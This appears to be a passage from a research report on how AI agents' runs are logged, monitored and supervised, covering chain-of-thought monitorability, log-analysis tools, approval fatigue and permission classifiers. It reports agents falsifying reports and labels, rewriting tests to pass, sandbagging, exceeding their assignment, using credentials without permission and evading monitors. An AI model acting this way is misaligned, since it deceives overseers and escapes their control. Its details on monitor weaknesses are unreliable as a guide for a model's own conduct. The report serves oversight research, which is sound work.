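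The suites' scoring methods have weaknesses. Fixed rules for forbidden calls produce consistent results, but in Cartagena and Teixeira's study they also flagged 3.8% of legitimate runs overall and 14.2% of DeepSeek's. Rules that check one call at a time can miss harm that arises from a sequence of acceptable calls. A model judge can assess the whole run but may disagree with people. In ToolEmu, a suite that also simulates the tools, the automatic judge agreed only moderately with human raters (a kappa of 0.478, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

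Adding a few sentences changed GPT-5.2's rate of safe runs by 57 percentage points. The company that runs a pipeline would therefore learn more by repeating the tests in its own harness, and again whenever it changes the instructions or the model.

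## What a reader can learn from the records of agent runs

Both tests and paid jobs leave records of the agent's run, called trajectories. Anyone who wants to know what an agent did and why has to work it out from these records. Even a complete trajectory can be hard to interpret because it mixes different kinds of evidence. The harness can log tool calls and their results as they happen, but the model itself writes the rest, including its chain of thought, messages to other agents and final report.

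### Actions and the permission behind them

Tool calls are the best evidence of what happened. In the invoice repair, the edit to the old test appears in the log whether or not the subagent mentions it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on a model released that September, concludes that a monitor could often recognise highly destructive actions without seeing any reasoning.

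Smaller violations are harder to recognise because they depend on what the user allowed. In one simulated job, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra found a secret key in a running service's settings and used it to read Slack messages. OpenAI's monitor flagged this as serious because the conversation contained no explicit permission to take the key. A reader with the tool calls but not the conversation could not have made that judgement.

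A reader can also learn little about an agent's intent from its actions. If an agent does badly in a safety test, its tool calls may look much the same whether it lacked the ability or underperformed on purpose (*sandbagging*). OpenAI gives this as a reason to read the chain of thought as well.

### The final report

The final report is the easiest part of a run's record to read, but it can be false. OpenAI measured how often models misled the user in their final reports on coding tasks, for example by claiming to have run a check they had not run. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol did this about four times as often as Astra, a later model. In another test, where the task needed a search tool that wasn't working, Sol was ten times as likely as Astra to leave the problem out of its final message. OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty and removed the standing instructions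 that normally discourage it, so the results don't show how many ordinary reports are false.

An earlier model had the same problem. *Welcome to Docent*, the manual for log-reading software from the research lab Transluce, refers to the lab's investigation of how OpenAI's o3 claimed to have taken actions it had not taken.

A reader can check a false claim such as "all tests pass" against the test output. An omission is harder to catch, because the reader has to know what else happened. Asking the agent helps less when the reader can see only its reply. In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), researchers asked models follow-up questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" and passed the results to a monitor. The monitor improved more when it could read the chain of thought behind the reply than when it had the reply alone. If the shop manager asked whether anything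 else had changed, she would get the reply without the chain of thought.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had Astra label data in a simulated research task. Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, but when Apollo asked about these cases afterwards, Astra sometimes repeated the false claim to a human or failed to correct it.

### Readable reasoning and complete reasoning

An agent's chain of thought can reveal intent that its actions alone do not. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra simulated cybersecurity exercises, and in some runs Astra attacked targets outside its assignment. In a subset of runs where this was more likely, Astra always considered in its chain of thought what the assignment allowed, so it had not overlooked the limits. But it also often considered that the environment might be simulated, so AISI could not tell whether it would have attacked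 a real target.

Ideally a chain of thought would be *faithful*, meaning that it reflects the process that produced the answer. Nobody can measure this directly, because nobody can fully interpret a model's internal computation. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) therefore measured two simpler properties. *Legibility* is whether a person can follow the text. *Coverage* is whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate each from 0 to 4.

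They tested five models on difficult problems and rated only the reasoning behind correct answers. Converted to percentages, average legibility ranged from 97.3% for Qwen3 235B to 99.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Average coverage ranged from 95.3% for Qwen3 to 99.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the original scale, no chain of thought scored below 2 for legibility. The main faults were repetitive or convoluted arguments, missing calculations, and DeepSeek-R1's occasional switches into Chinese.

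This is good evidence that outcome-based training had not made these models' reasoning unreadable by late 2025. The rater also passed a basic check, since its scores fell when the researchers scrambled the text or removed steps. A second rater, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave similar results, but it comes from the same company as the first, so the two could share a bias. The benchmarks were self-contained questions and puzzles, much shorter than a two-hour repair with a dozen files open.

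A chain of thought can also get a full coverage score and still leave out something important. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, an article on an AI news site, reports that Anthropic examined the internal workings of its model Claude Mythos Preview during behavioural tests. In about 29% of transcripts, the model suspected it was being tested but didn't write that down. It didn't need that thought to solve the task, so leaving it out would not have lowered the coverage score. The repair subagent could likewise have fixed the invoices without writing down why it changed the old test.

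Sometimes the stated reasons are clear but wrong. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues asked models whether X was bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y was bigger than X. Models sometimes answered yes to both and gave a coherent argument each time. A reader with only one of the two records might have found nothing wrong. *TRACE* (2026), a proposal for making agents' reasoning auditable, summarises related experiments in which answers stayed the same after researchers cut or corrupted the chain of thought. In other experiments it summarises, reasoning models that had exploited a hint mentioned doing so less than half the time.

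### Measuring what a monitor can find out

These findings show that the chain of thought is incomplete, but it may still be useful. OpenAI defines *monitorability* as a monitor's ability to predict properties of an agent's behaviour, such as whether the agent cheated. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, sets out tests and a score for it. In some tests, the researchers change the task, for instance by adding a hint, and the monitor must tell whether the change influenced the answer. In others, the monitor must identify which steps the model took, or judge whether the result has a property such as reward hacking.

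The score, called g-mean², multiplies the share of true cases that the monitor catches by the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 90% of the cheating runs and clears 80% of the honest ones scores 0.72. A monitor that flags every run scores zero because it clears none of the honest ones.

In December 2025, OpenAI reported results from 13 such evaluations, covering 24 environments. In almost every one, a monitor did substantially better with the chain of thought than with only the actions and final outputs. Longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. Monitorability was very low, however, in a test of whether models reasoned openly about flattering the user.

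OpenAI also found that a small model that reasons for longer can be about as capable as a large model that reasons briefly, and easier to monitor. Small subagents could therefore leave better records than large ones if the company running them paid for the extra reasoning. But OpenAI trained each model only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

### How training can change the reasoning text

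OpenAI gives three ways reinforcement learning could reduce monitorability even if no one scores the chain of thought. Length limits give a model an incentive to write less, as Kimi K2's token limits might. A model may learn to avoid lines of reasoning that tend to lead to low-reward answers. Training also causes random drift. In the two large training runs OpenAI examined in 2025, monitorability rose at first and then changed little. OpenAI warned that much larger runs might turn out differently.

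Rewarding or penalising the text itself is riskier. Suppose a developer penalised the repair subagent whenever its chain of thought mentioned editing a test. The subagent could avoid the penalty by leaving the test alone, or by editing it without mentioning it. If the tests pass either way, both earn the same reward, so training could teach either. The developer would then see fewer mentions and might wrongly conclude that the subagent had stopped editing tests.

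It would also have lost a useful warning. In an earlier training run, OpenAI used a monitor that read an agent's chain of thought, actions and outputs, and found it very successful at flagging attempts to subvert unit tests. The agent discovered two reward hacks during that run that affected nearly all the training environments.

Developers can apply this pressure by accident. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had exposed the chain of thought to the reward function in about 8% of Mythos Preview's training episodes. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had affected less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples.

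Redwood thinks that someone reading 100 random samples of what the reward function received would probably have caught the larger error. That error affected 8% of samples, so a reader who knew what to look for would have had a more than 99.9% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.92^100). For the smaller error, the chance would have been at most 1%. Redwood says that the exposure significantly reduces its confidence in using Mythos Preview's reasoning to detect misbehaviour, and adds that Anthropic's own risk assessment did not rely much on monitoring the chain of thought.

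In a follow-up to their reward hacking experiments, Golechha and colleagues compared two training runs in which models learned to exploit loopholes after being told not to. One run used a less obvious form of pressure, a *KL penalty*, which discourages a model from moving far from its original behaviour. The model's reasoning matched its hacking in the run without the penalty, but not in the run with it. The penalty may have kept the reasoning close to that of an obedient model while the reward changed the actions, but two runs are too few to show that the penalty caused the difference. Kimi K2's training formula contains a similar restraint.

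### Decreased monitorability in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was better aligned than Sol but that its monitorability had decreased. The system card gives measurements of both.

| OpenAI's measurement | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a warning or barrier in a test | 64% | 19% |
| Flags for serious misbehaviour in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |
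| Simulated coding tasks in which the reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated | 2.8% | 9.6% |
| Followed instructions about the form or content of its chain of thought (750 to 1,250 tokens long) | 16.1% | 60.9% |

Most of the decrease came from Astra writing shorter chains of thought, some of them empty or nearly empty, which left out or weakened the evidence a monitor needed. The gap mostly closed when OpenAI compared chains of thought of the same longer length, but it remained in a test involving destructive actions and in one using health questions. In these two tests, the researchers' change to the task affected Astra's answers, but the reasons Astra gave in its chain of thought seemed unrelated to the change.

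Astra's wording also made its workarounds harder to recognize. In coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, it often described its workaround as normal restructuring of the code, while Sol more openly described its own as a way around the constraint. OpenAI does not think this was necessarily deliberate. Someone reading the record of the invoice repair would face the same difficulty if the subagent had written "update outdated test" instead of "change the test so my fix passes".

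The last row of the table shows *controllability*, a model's ability to shape its chain of thought on request. Researchers may, for example, tell it to write only in lowercase or to think about something unrelated to the question. Readers have less reason to trust a chain of thought if the model can write what it likes there. OpenAI had earlier found its models' weakness at this reassuring, as the title *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* suggests. GPT-5.5 succeeded only 1.7% of the time at the length shown in the table.

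OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not significantly reward or penalise Astra's chain of thought directly. It is still investigating why controllability rose during reinforcement learning, but the rise was correlated with Astra's ability to do tasks without writing any reasoning. AISI's tests suggest that the length of task a model can do this way may have grown about tenfold. The 2025 finding that reinforcement learning did little harm is therefore not a safe guide to newer models, although OpenAI has not shown that reinforcement learning caused the overall decrease.

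The evidence that Astra can evade monitors is less alarming because much of it comes from tests in which Astra was told to do so. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning for a hard task inside unrelated text, so misbehaviour that needs a lot of reasoning should remain visible. A monitor that was designed for one set of sabotage tests and could read the full trajectory caught almost every attempt. OpenAI's ordinary monitoring system did less well and sometimes failed to give an attempt the highest priority, the level that alerts the security team.

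The lower monitorability also weakens the evidence that Astra is better aligned, because OpenAI used the chain of thought to identify misbehaviour in the simulated coding tasks. If the monitor misses more of Astra's misbehaviour, it will flag Astra less often than Sol even if both behave equally badly. This could explain the whole difference only if the monitor were less than half as likely to catch serious misbehaviour by Astra as by Sol (34/73 is about 0.47). That seems unlikely for acts such as deleting data, which are visible in the tool calls, but a smaller difference in detection could exaggerate the improvement.

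### Messages between agents

Messages between agents show how a request changed along the way. An investigator could compare the manager's sentence about invoices with the orchestrator's prompt to the repair subagent to see whether an important condition was lost. But the messages can mislead, because an agent may act on something other than its instructions and leave that out of its report.

Some communication between agents is unplanned. After an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI examined how often agents working on similar cybersecurity problems looked for other agents. Sol speculated about other agents and possible contact with them in 43% of a sample of its runs. Astra did so in under 4%, and arguably tried to make contact in 0.2%. In another test, agents doing a browsing task could reach a message board that contained improper instructions. Sol engaged with the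 board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%, while Astra engaged with it in 27% and never followed them.

These tests involved separate agents that had no reason to work together. OpenAI says the tests do not measure whether agents contact other agents that belong to the same user and run in the same Codex harness, a behavior it had noticed in internal testing. That setting is closer to an ordinary pipeline, where some communication is intended and a reader has to distinguish it from communication that is not.

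Another model usually reads these messages. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* addresses whether weaker models can follow a stronger model's reasoning, which matters when a company uses a cheap model as the monitor. Emmons and colleagues treat legibility to people as a lower bound on legibility in general because they assume a monitor can understand at least as much as a person. A small monitor may understand less than a person, so its failure to flag a run may mean only that it couldn't follow the reasoning.

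### Reasoning that customers cannot read

Several of these measurements require the original chain of thought, but many customers get only a summary and an encrypted copy, as with Codex. A summary can be easier to read than the original and so hide the problems that researchers look for, such as a switch between languages or a missing step.

The same restriction affects researchers. Emmons and colleagues could evaluate only models whose internal reasoning they had access to. Apollo could read Astra's chain of thought for two days of its three-day evaluation, but it could not read Sol's, so it had to compare Astra with GPT-5.5. OpenAI has published many of its monitorability evaluations, but not those that depend on private or restricted data. Outsiders can run the published ones on models with open reasoning, but they would need the developer's cooperation to run them on a model whose reasoning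 is encrypted.

When a run becomes too long for the context window, the harness can replace earlier steps with a shorter version, a process called *compaction*. Meridian Labs' guide to Inspect Scout, an open-source tool for analysing transcripts, lists compaction among the complications the tool can handle. A reader can see what the agent lost if the harness keeps the original steps. Otherwise, someone investigating the invoice repair might not discover that the subagent had read the shop's tax rule and then lost it.

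Most systems in which models reason in numbers are still research projects. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, and in *latent reasoning* it works through a problem in that form without writing words. Some experimental systems also pass these numbers between agents in place of text. A harness could save every number, but a person could not read them, so investigators would need tools for interpreting a model's internal state. Anthropic used such tools to find the suspicions that Mythos Preview had not written down, but they do not replace a transcript that a customer can read.

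Fortune (2026) reported that one product, Astra, uses a related design called looped Transformers. The model runs its internal numbers through the same layers repeatedly, so it can do more computation before it writes the next word. Several safety experts told Fortune they feared that other companies would copy and extend the technique until people could not read a model's reasoning at all, though they were not necessarily worried about Astra's own reasoning. OpenAI is quite confident that the design did not cause the increase in Astra's controllability. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning.

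### What software finds in the logs

Where the records are readable, software can search far more of them than people can. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks and collected 2.5 billion tokens of model calls. They then used Transluce's program Docent, which uses a language model to look for behaviour that a researcher has described. The main analysis covered 1,634 transcripts from three of the benchmarks.

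The records of agent runs show that some agents passed benchmarks without solving the tasks. In eight cases, an agent found the benchmark's answers online, and in others agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests. The records also show that some failures were much worse than others. A web agent that declines to answer and one that leaks the user's credit card details both score zero, and some agents booked flights with the wrong card.

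Other findings were faults in the tests themselves. In about 40% of failed tasks, an agent had run into an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file. On another benchmark, Kapoor and colleagues used Docent to find that the standard harness included test questions in its examples, so they discarded those results. The error was not visible in the scores, and they had already paid for the runs when they found it.

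Government evaluators use similar methods. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* explains that average pass rates can hide important detail, and that the institute's tests produce thousands of transcripts, each equivalent to dozens of pages. *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes using AI tools to find and fix cases where models cheated in the center's evaluations.

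### When a model judges a model

Kapoor and colleagues measured Docent's *precision*, the share of its flags that are correct, by examining a sample of the runs it had flagged. Precision doesn't show how many cases Docent missed. If Docent flagged 100 of the 1,634 transcripts and people confirmed 90 of them, its precision would be 90%, but there could be 10 or 200 more cases among the remaining 1,534.

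OpenAI's examination of its own monitor shows how such errors arise. In a test of whether agents had obtained consent, OpenAI found that most of the apparent failures to detect Astra's behaviour that it reviewed by hand were disagreements between the monitor and the model that graded it, for instance about which file operation needed confirmation. In two of Sol's runs, long chains of thought led the monitor to misjudge matters such as whether approval had come before the code ran. In the coding tests, the monitor flagged some of Sol's innocent runs as cheating because Sol had tried suspicious shortcuts and then undone them. A model's monitorability score can therefore change partly because of the monitor.

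A judge also needs a clear definition of what to look for. Transluce's Docent turns a vague description such as "cheating" into a detailed procedure that a model can apply. But in the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Schwettmann of Transluce points out that even people find it hard to agree on what counts as sycophancy, or excessive flattery. If two people label 100 runs and disagree about 20, a judge that matches one of them perfectly is still wrong about 20 runs by the other's standard.

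Toolmakers have responded by making the judges easier to check. Inspect Scout compares its scanners with human-labelled examples, and AISI designed Transect so that evaluators can check an interpretation against the transcript. Such checks can miss parts of a larger system. Anthropic amended its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Mythos Preview to clarify that it had stress-tested one key component of its monitoring system, not the whole. In November 2026, the survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) still listed two basic problems as unsolved: whether logs contain enough evidence, and whether software draws valid conclusions from them.

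## Studies of people who supervise agents

Most research on people who read and act on agents' work is about programmers. They are a favourable case for oversight because they can read and test what an agent produced.

### How experienced developers supervise

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, 12 of whom used agents daily, in July and August 2025. They asked what the developers did before, during and after an agent's run, and found four forms of oversight.

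*Control in advance* means setting limits before handing over a task, for instance with a list of things the agent may never delete or a file of standing instructions. Some participants put a lot of time into this, while others kept the default settings. One had no choice because another team had set up the agent.

In *joint planning*, the developer and the agent draft a plan together, and the developer splits the work into pieces small enough to test separately. If the agent keeps misunderstanding the task, some developers write the crucial lines themselves and leave the rest to the agent.

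*Live monitoring* means watching the agent work and stopping it if necessary. Participants rarely did this, and when they did, they mostly glanced at the work and relied on rough signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. Correcting an agent halfway through was unreliable, so one developer would stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that monitoring was rare because the tasks were small and a developer could wait for the result. If so, their findings may not apply to agents that work alone for hours.

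The interviews dealt mostly with *later review*. Developers read the changed lines, ran tests or had another model check the work. One who worked on a large shared system said, "I read every single line. I approve every single line." Another let agents work freely on prototypes. Participants found the agent's code harder to review than their own, and after each fix they felt they had to reread all of it in case the agent had changed something else.

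To save time, they treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and skimmed outputs and summaries for anything odd. They tended to trust the agent in unfamiliar territory, like the developer who shipped a feature in a programming language he or she had not known a month earlier. One participant argued that nobody would need to look at the code if people took full responsibility for the tests. That condition was not met in the invoice example, where the repair subagent rewrote a test.

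Twelve of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, partly because confidentiality agreements discouraged developers elsewhere from taking part. All were experienced users, mostly at companies with generous budgets. The interviews are good evidence that some skilled developers knowingly skip live monitoring and rely on test results instead of reading the output, and of how they explain these choices. They don't establish how common this is, or how many faults get through as a result, because the researchers did not compare the interviews with records of the participants' work. Dhanorkar and colleagues also acknowledge that the four forms partly reflect how they divided their questions into before, during and after a run.

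### Whether supervision wears down the supervisor

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. An operator who watches an automatic system has to take over when it fails, but gets little practice while it works and loses track of what it is doing. A better system therefore leaves the operator less prepared for the rare emergency. Mitchell and colleagues argue in their position paper that "oversight degrades the overseer", applying Bainbridge's point to AI agents.

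Much of the evidence they cite comes from people who used AI or other automation for their own work. It includes studies that found people lost skills, thought less critically and became less vigilant, and an early experiment in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed reduced brain connectivity. Their evidence on agents specifically comes from developers' published complaints about tedious supervision and from the interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues. Passi is an author of both papers, so the two are not independent.

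None of the evidence Mitchell and colleagues describe comes from tracking people who supervise agents and measuring whether they get worse at it, so the claim that supervising agents has the same effect as using AI is an inference, though a reasonable one. Mitchell and colleagues also infer a feedback loop. A tired supervisor approves plans that sound confident and are easy to skim. If developers count those approvals as successes when they train the next model, it will produce more such plans, and supervisors will scrutinise them even less. Mitchell and colleagues call this loop "potential" and support it with findings that people prefer models that flatter them.

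Supervisors may miss more faults because they are tired, have too much to read or have lost skill. A break would fix tiredness and more reviewers would fix overload, but neither would restore lost skill, which was Bainbridge's worry. Researchers could test for lost skill by giving rested people runs with planted faults every few months, with plenty of time to read them. If people who supervise agents all day still did as well after two years as colleagues who write their own code, that would be evidence against the argument that supervising erodes skill.

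Mitchell and colleagues answer three alternative views:

- *People will adapt, as they did to search engines.* They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise as they happen. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents improve.
- *Better tools and explanations will solve the problem.* They partly agree, but point out that explanations can be wrong, that people rarely read them closely and that no display cures a reviewer's exhaustion.
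- *Better-aligned models will make oversight unnecessary.* They reply that nobody has demonstrated such models, and that training on human approval won't produce them if the approvals come from people who have stopped paying attention.

The reply about adaptation is the least certain, because it depends on predicting how people will behave after years with a technology that few have used for that long. The reply about tools has some experimental support. The paper recommends rotating reviewers, enforcing breaks, having people regularly do the work without AI, and asking them to record their own view before they see the agent's. It concedes that users may dislike these measures and that tracking how well people review is a form of workplace surveillance.

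### Twice as many code changes, fewer comments

Programmers usually propose changes to shared code in a *pull request*, which a colleague can review before the change is merged. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers, from January 2024 to April 2026. The monthly number of pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 to 44.3. By the end of the study period, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

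The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that software reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

Human work increased even though the share of pull requests with human comments fell, because the total grew so much. If these shares cover roughly the same periods as the growth in volume, people commented on about 1.7 times as many pull requests as before (3.1 × 21/39), while about nine times as many went without any human review (3.1 × 32/11). The typical reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month while silent approvals roughly doubled, which looks more like overload than lost skill.

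The usual measures of quality changed little. The share of pull requests that were merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues treat as essentially flat, and the share that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. The merge rate is a weak measure of quality because it also depends on how lenient reviewers are.

Reverts come after that decision but have a similar weakness, because somebody has to notice a fault and choose to undo the change instead of patching it. Suppose 4 in 100 changes are faulty and the team reverts half of them, for a revert rate of 2%. If weaker review doubled the faulty changes to 8 in 100 and the team reverted only a quarter of them, the rate would still be 2%. Some faults also take months to appear. The invoice shop might not discover its tax error until the end of the quarter, and a programmer would then probably write a fix instead of reverting the change.

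He and colleagues add that developers may use AI for safer changes, and that counting reverts misses security incidents and code that becomes hard to maintain. They also checked whether developers soon had to repair their AI-authored changes. Within 7 or 14 days of merging one, the developer was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the same codebase. However, the researchers couldn't see which files each change modified, so they couldn't link a fix to the fault it repaired. They conclude that quality did not suddenly collapse, and the data support no stronger conclusion. Experts could learn more by reviewing a random sample of merged changes from before and after, without knowing the date or whether AI wrote them.

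Evidence from other projects is mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79.0% of merged open-source pull requests that people made with AI received no outside review or comment. By contrast, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of the five agents it studied drew more comments on average than human ones. Similarly, He and colleagues found that after the company set its target, AI-authored pull requests drew about 9% more human comments than the same developer's other pull requests that month, and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merging.

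Who submits the code may explain part of the disagreement. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) studied 224 organisations and found that people reviewed AI pull requests less often than others, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may have caused it. Human comments per 1,000 lines fell for all pull requests, including those with no sign of AI. Comparing AI-written with human-written code could therefore miss a general decline in attention.

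Teams also choose what to review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that most open-source projects merge almost nothing unreviewed. Among projects that do merge unreviewed changes, 69% of agents' changes to tests went in without review, compared with 41% of their restructuring changes and 25% of their bug fixes. For human-written changes, the rates were about 8% to 14%. Reviewers probably see test changes as low-risk because tests don't run in the finished product. But if developers also treat passed tests as proof of correct code, as the interviews suggest, skipping review of tests is risky.

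### Experiments with known faults

To measure what share of faults reviewers miss, researchers need experiments in which they know where the faults are, because nobody knows the total number of faults behind workplace data.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people using Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system whose agent uses a web browser. In one task from the first study, participants had the agent work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Participants could watch and correct the agent, but 10 of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong result.

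In the final study, each person judged eight finished runs, half of which had wrong answers. They used the ordinary log for four runs and a new display for the other four. The display listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions and linked each to the evidence. People who spotted an error took an average of 230 seconds with the display and 271 with the log. Overall accuracy rose only from 73% with the log to 77% with the display.

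The detailed results imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers whether they used the new display or the log. The new display's small gain came entirely from people rejecting two fewer correct answers. When people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the log. One possible reason for the higher confidence is that the new display put a green tick beside any requirement the agent had wrongly counted as met. Twelve people are too few to rule out a modest benefit, but the result supports Mitchell and colleagues' doubts about relying on better tools.

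Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 people outside the software industry. Each supervised the same simulated day, in which an assistant tried to take 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group was asked to approve each action. For a second group, a model allowed the routine actions and asked about the rest. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for reading private information, spending, sending and deleting.

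People who were asked to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones. In the other group, a screening model referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who blocked 53.9% of them, so every miss was a human decision. Being asked about fewer actions did not make people more careful, at least in a session of about 11 minutes.

The group with its own rules blocked the least, 97 of 245 actions, or 39.6%. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions that came back to them for approval. This group's result is less certain than the other two, because Yan recruited some of its members separately rather than assigning everyone at random. Some approvals may also have been sensible. Thirty of the 34 people who approved every action let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which the user might have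 welcomed.

The largest experiment is in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company paid 1,053 professional testers to work on code with Claude and replaced one permission request per session with a clearly dangerous command, which only 143 testers refused.

| Experiment | Who or what checked | Share of faults caught |
|---|---|---|
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues: wrong answers in finished runs | People, with either display | 54% |
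| Yan: seven unrequested actions among 18 | People asked about every action | 59.6% |
| Yan: the same actions | People asked after a model's screening | 53.9% |
| Yan: the same actions | People's own rules, with prompts for "ask" | 39.6% |
| Anthropic: one dangerous command per session | People asked for permission | 13.6% |
| Anthropic: the same commands | A classifier | 89% |

The low figure for Anthropic's testers may be partly due to how rarely anything was wrong. They saw one dangerous command among many routine ones, whereas more than a third of the actions in Yan's simulated day were unrequested. Yan's participants also read plain descriptions instead of computer commands. Dangerous actions are usually rare in real pipelines, so Anthropic's test is more realistic in that respect.

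### Letting a classifier decide what people see

*Approval fatigue* is the tendency to stop reading permission requests after approving many of them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, reports that Claude Code users accepted 93% of requests. By August the figure was 97%. Like the interruption rates, these figures are hard to interpret without knowing how many requests were bad. In the experiment, which is better evidence of fatigue, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose at random when the dangerous commands appeared, so people who click quickly may account for some of the drop.

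In auto mode, Anthropic's alternative to switching approval off, a model called a *classifier* decides whether each action may go ahead. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026.

Edits inside the project folder and actions that only read files skip the classifier. For most other actions, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that a persuasive excuse can't influence the decision. It also removes the tool results because they may contain an attacker's instructions. A quick check errs on the side of blocking, and a slower one reviews whatever the first flags. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries to find a safer approach. Claude Code goes back to asking the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.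 If the agent is running without a user, the run ends instead.

Subagents need extra checks because an orchestrator's prompt looks like a user's permission. The classifier checks a task when the orchestrator delegates it, while the user's request is still visible. It then reviews the subagent's actions before the results go back to the orchestrator.

In Anthropic's tests in March, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by employees. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user allowed. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, it could treat "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the history of the code.

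In the August experiment, the classifier caught 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. Testers caught six of the 116 it missed, so people who click through requests would add little as a second check. The testers were not protecting their own work, however. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in this result because auto mode lets agents run for longer. In real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Apollo Research also attacked the classifier with synthetic cases, and the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic improved it.

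Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has a similar system. Gomes and McPeak explain in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that its classifier can open files to see what a script would do before allowing it. The classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of chats have at least one interruption. Gomes and McPeak don't report how often it allows actions it should block, so these figures measure how often the system interrupts people but not how well it protects them.

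### Step-by-step approval and supervision by exception

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, ten of them dangerous. A person who reviewed all 10,000 and did as well as Anthropic's testers would stop one or two of the dangerous ones. At Anthropic's published rates, its classifier would stop eight or nine and wrongly block about 40 harmless actions. A careful reviewer who caught 95% of the dangerous actions would do slightly better than the classifier, but at ten seconds per action the review would take about 28 hours.

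Step-by-step approval suits short tasks, such as changing a live customer database, that involve a few consequential actions the reviewer understands. Anthropic still tells users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. In March, it conceded that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for people who already approved every action carefully.

Supervision by exception, in which people see only what a classifier or rule refers to them, suits long jobs where most actions are easy to undo and the dangerous ones fall into recognisable categories, such as deleting shared files or sending data outside the company. Its safety also depends on how people respond to the actions referred to them. If a classifier caught 89% of dangerous actions but referred each one to a person who approved 46% of them, as the screened group did in Yan's experiment, only 48% of dangerous actions would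 be stopped. Blocking the most harmful actions by default is safer. Anthropic does this with attempts to send secrets outside, which a user can allow only by leaving auto mode or running the command personally.

People may also judge a few large decisions better than many small ones. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents but only 3% of individual requests. This difference fits the developers' preference for planning with an agent over watching it work, though users may just disagree with plans more often.

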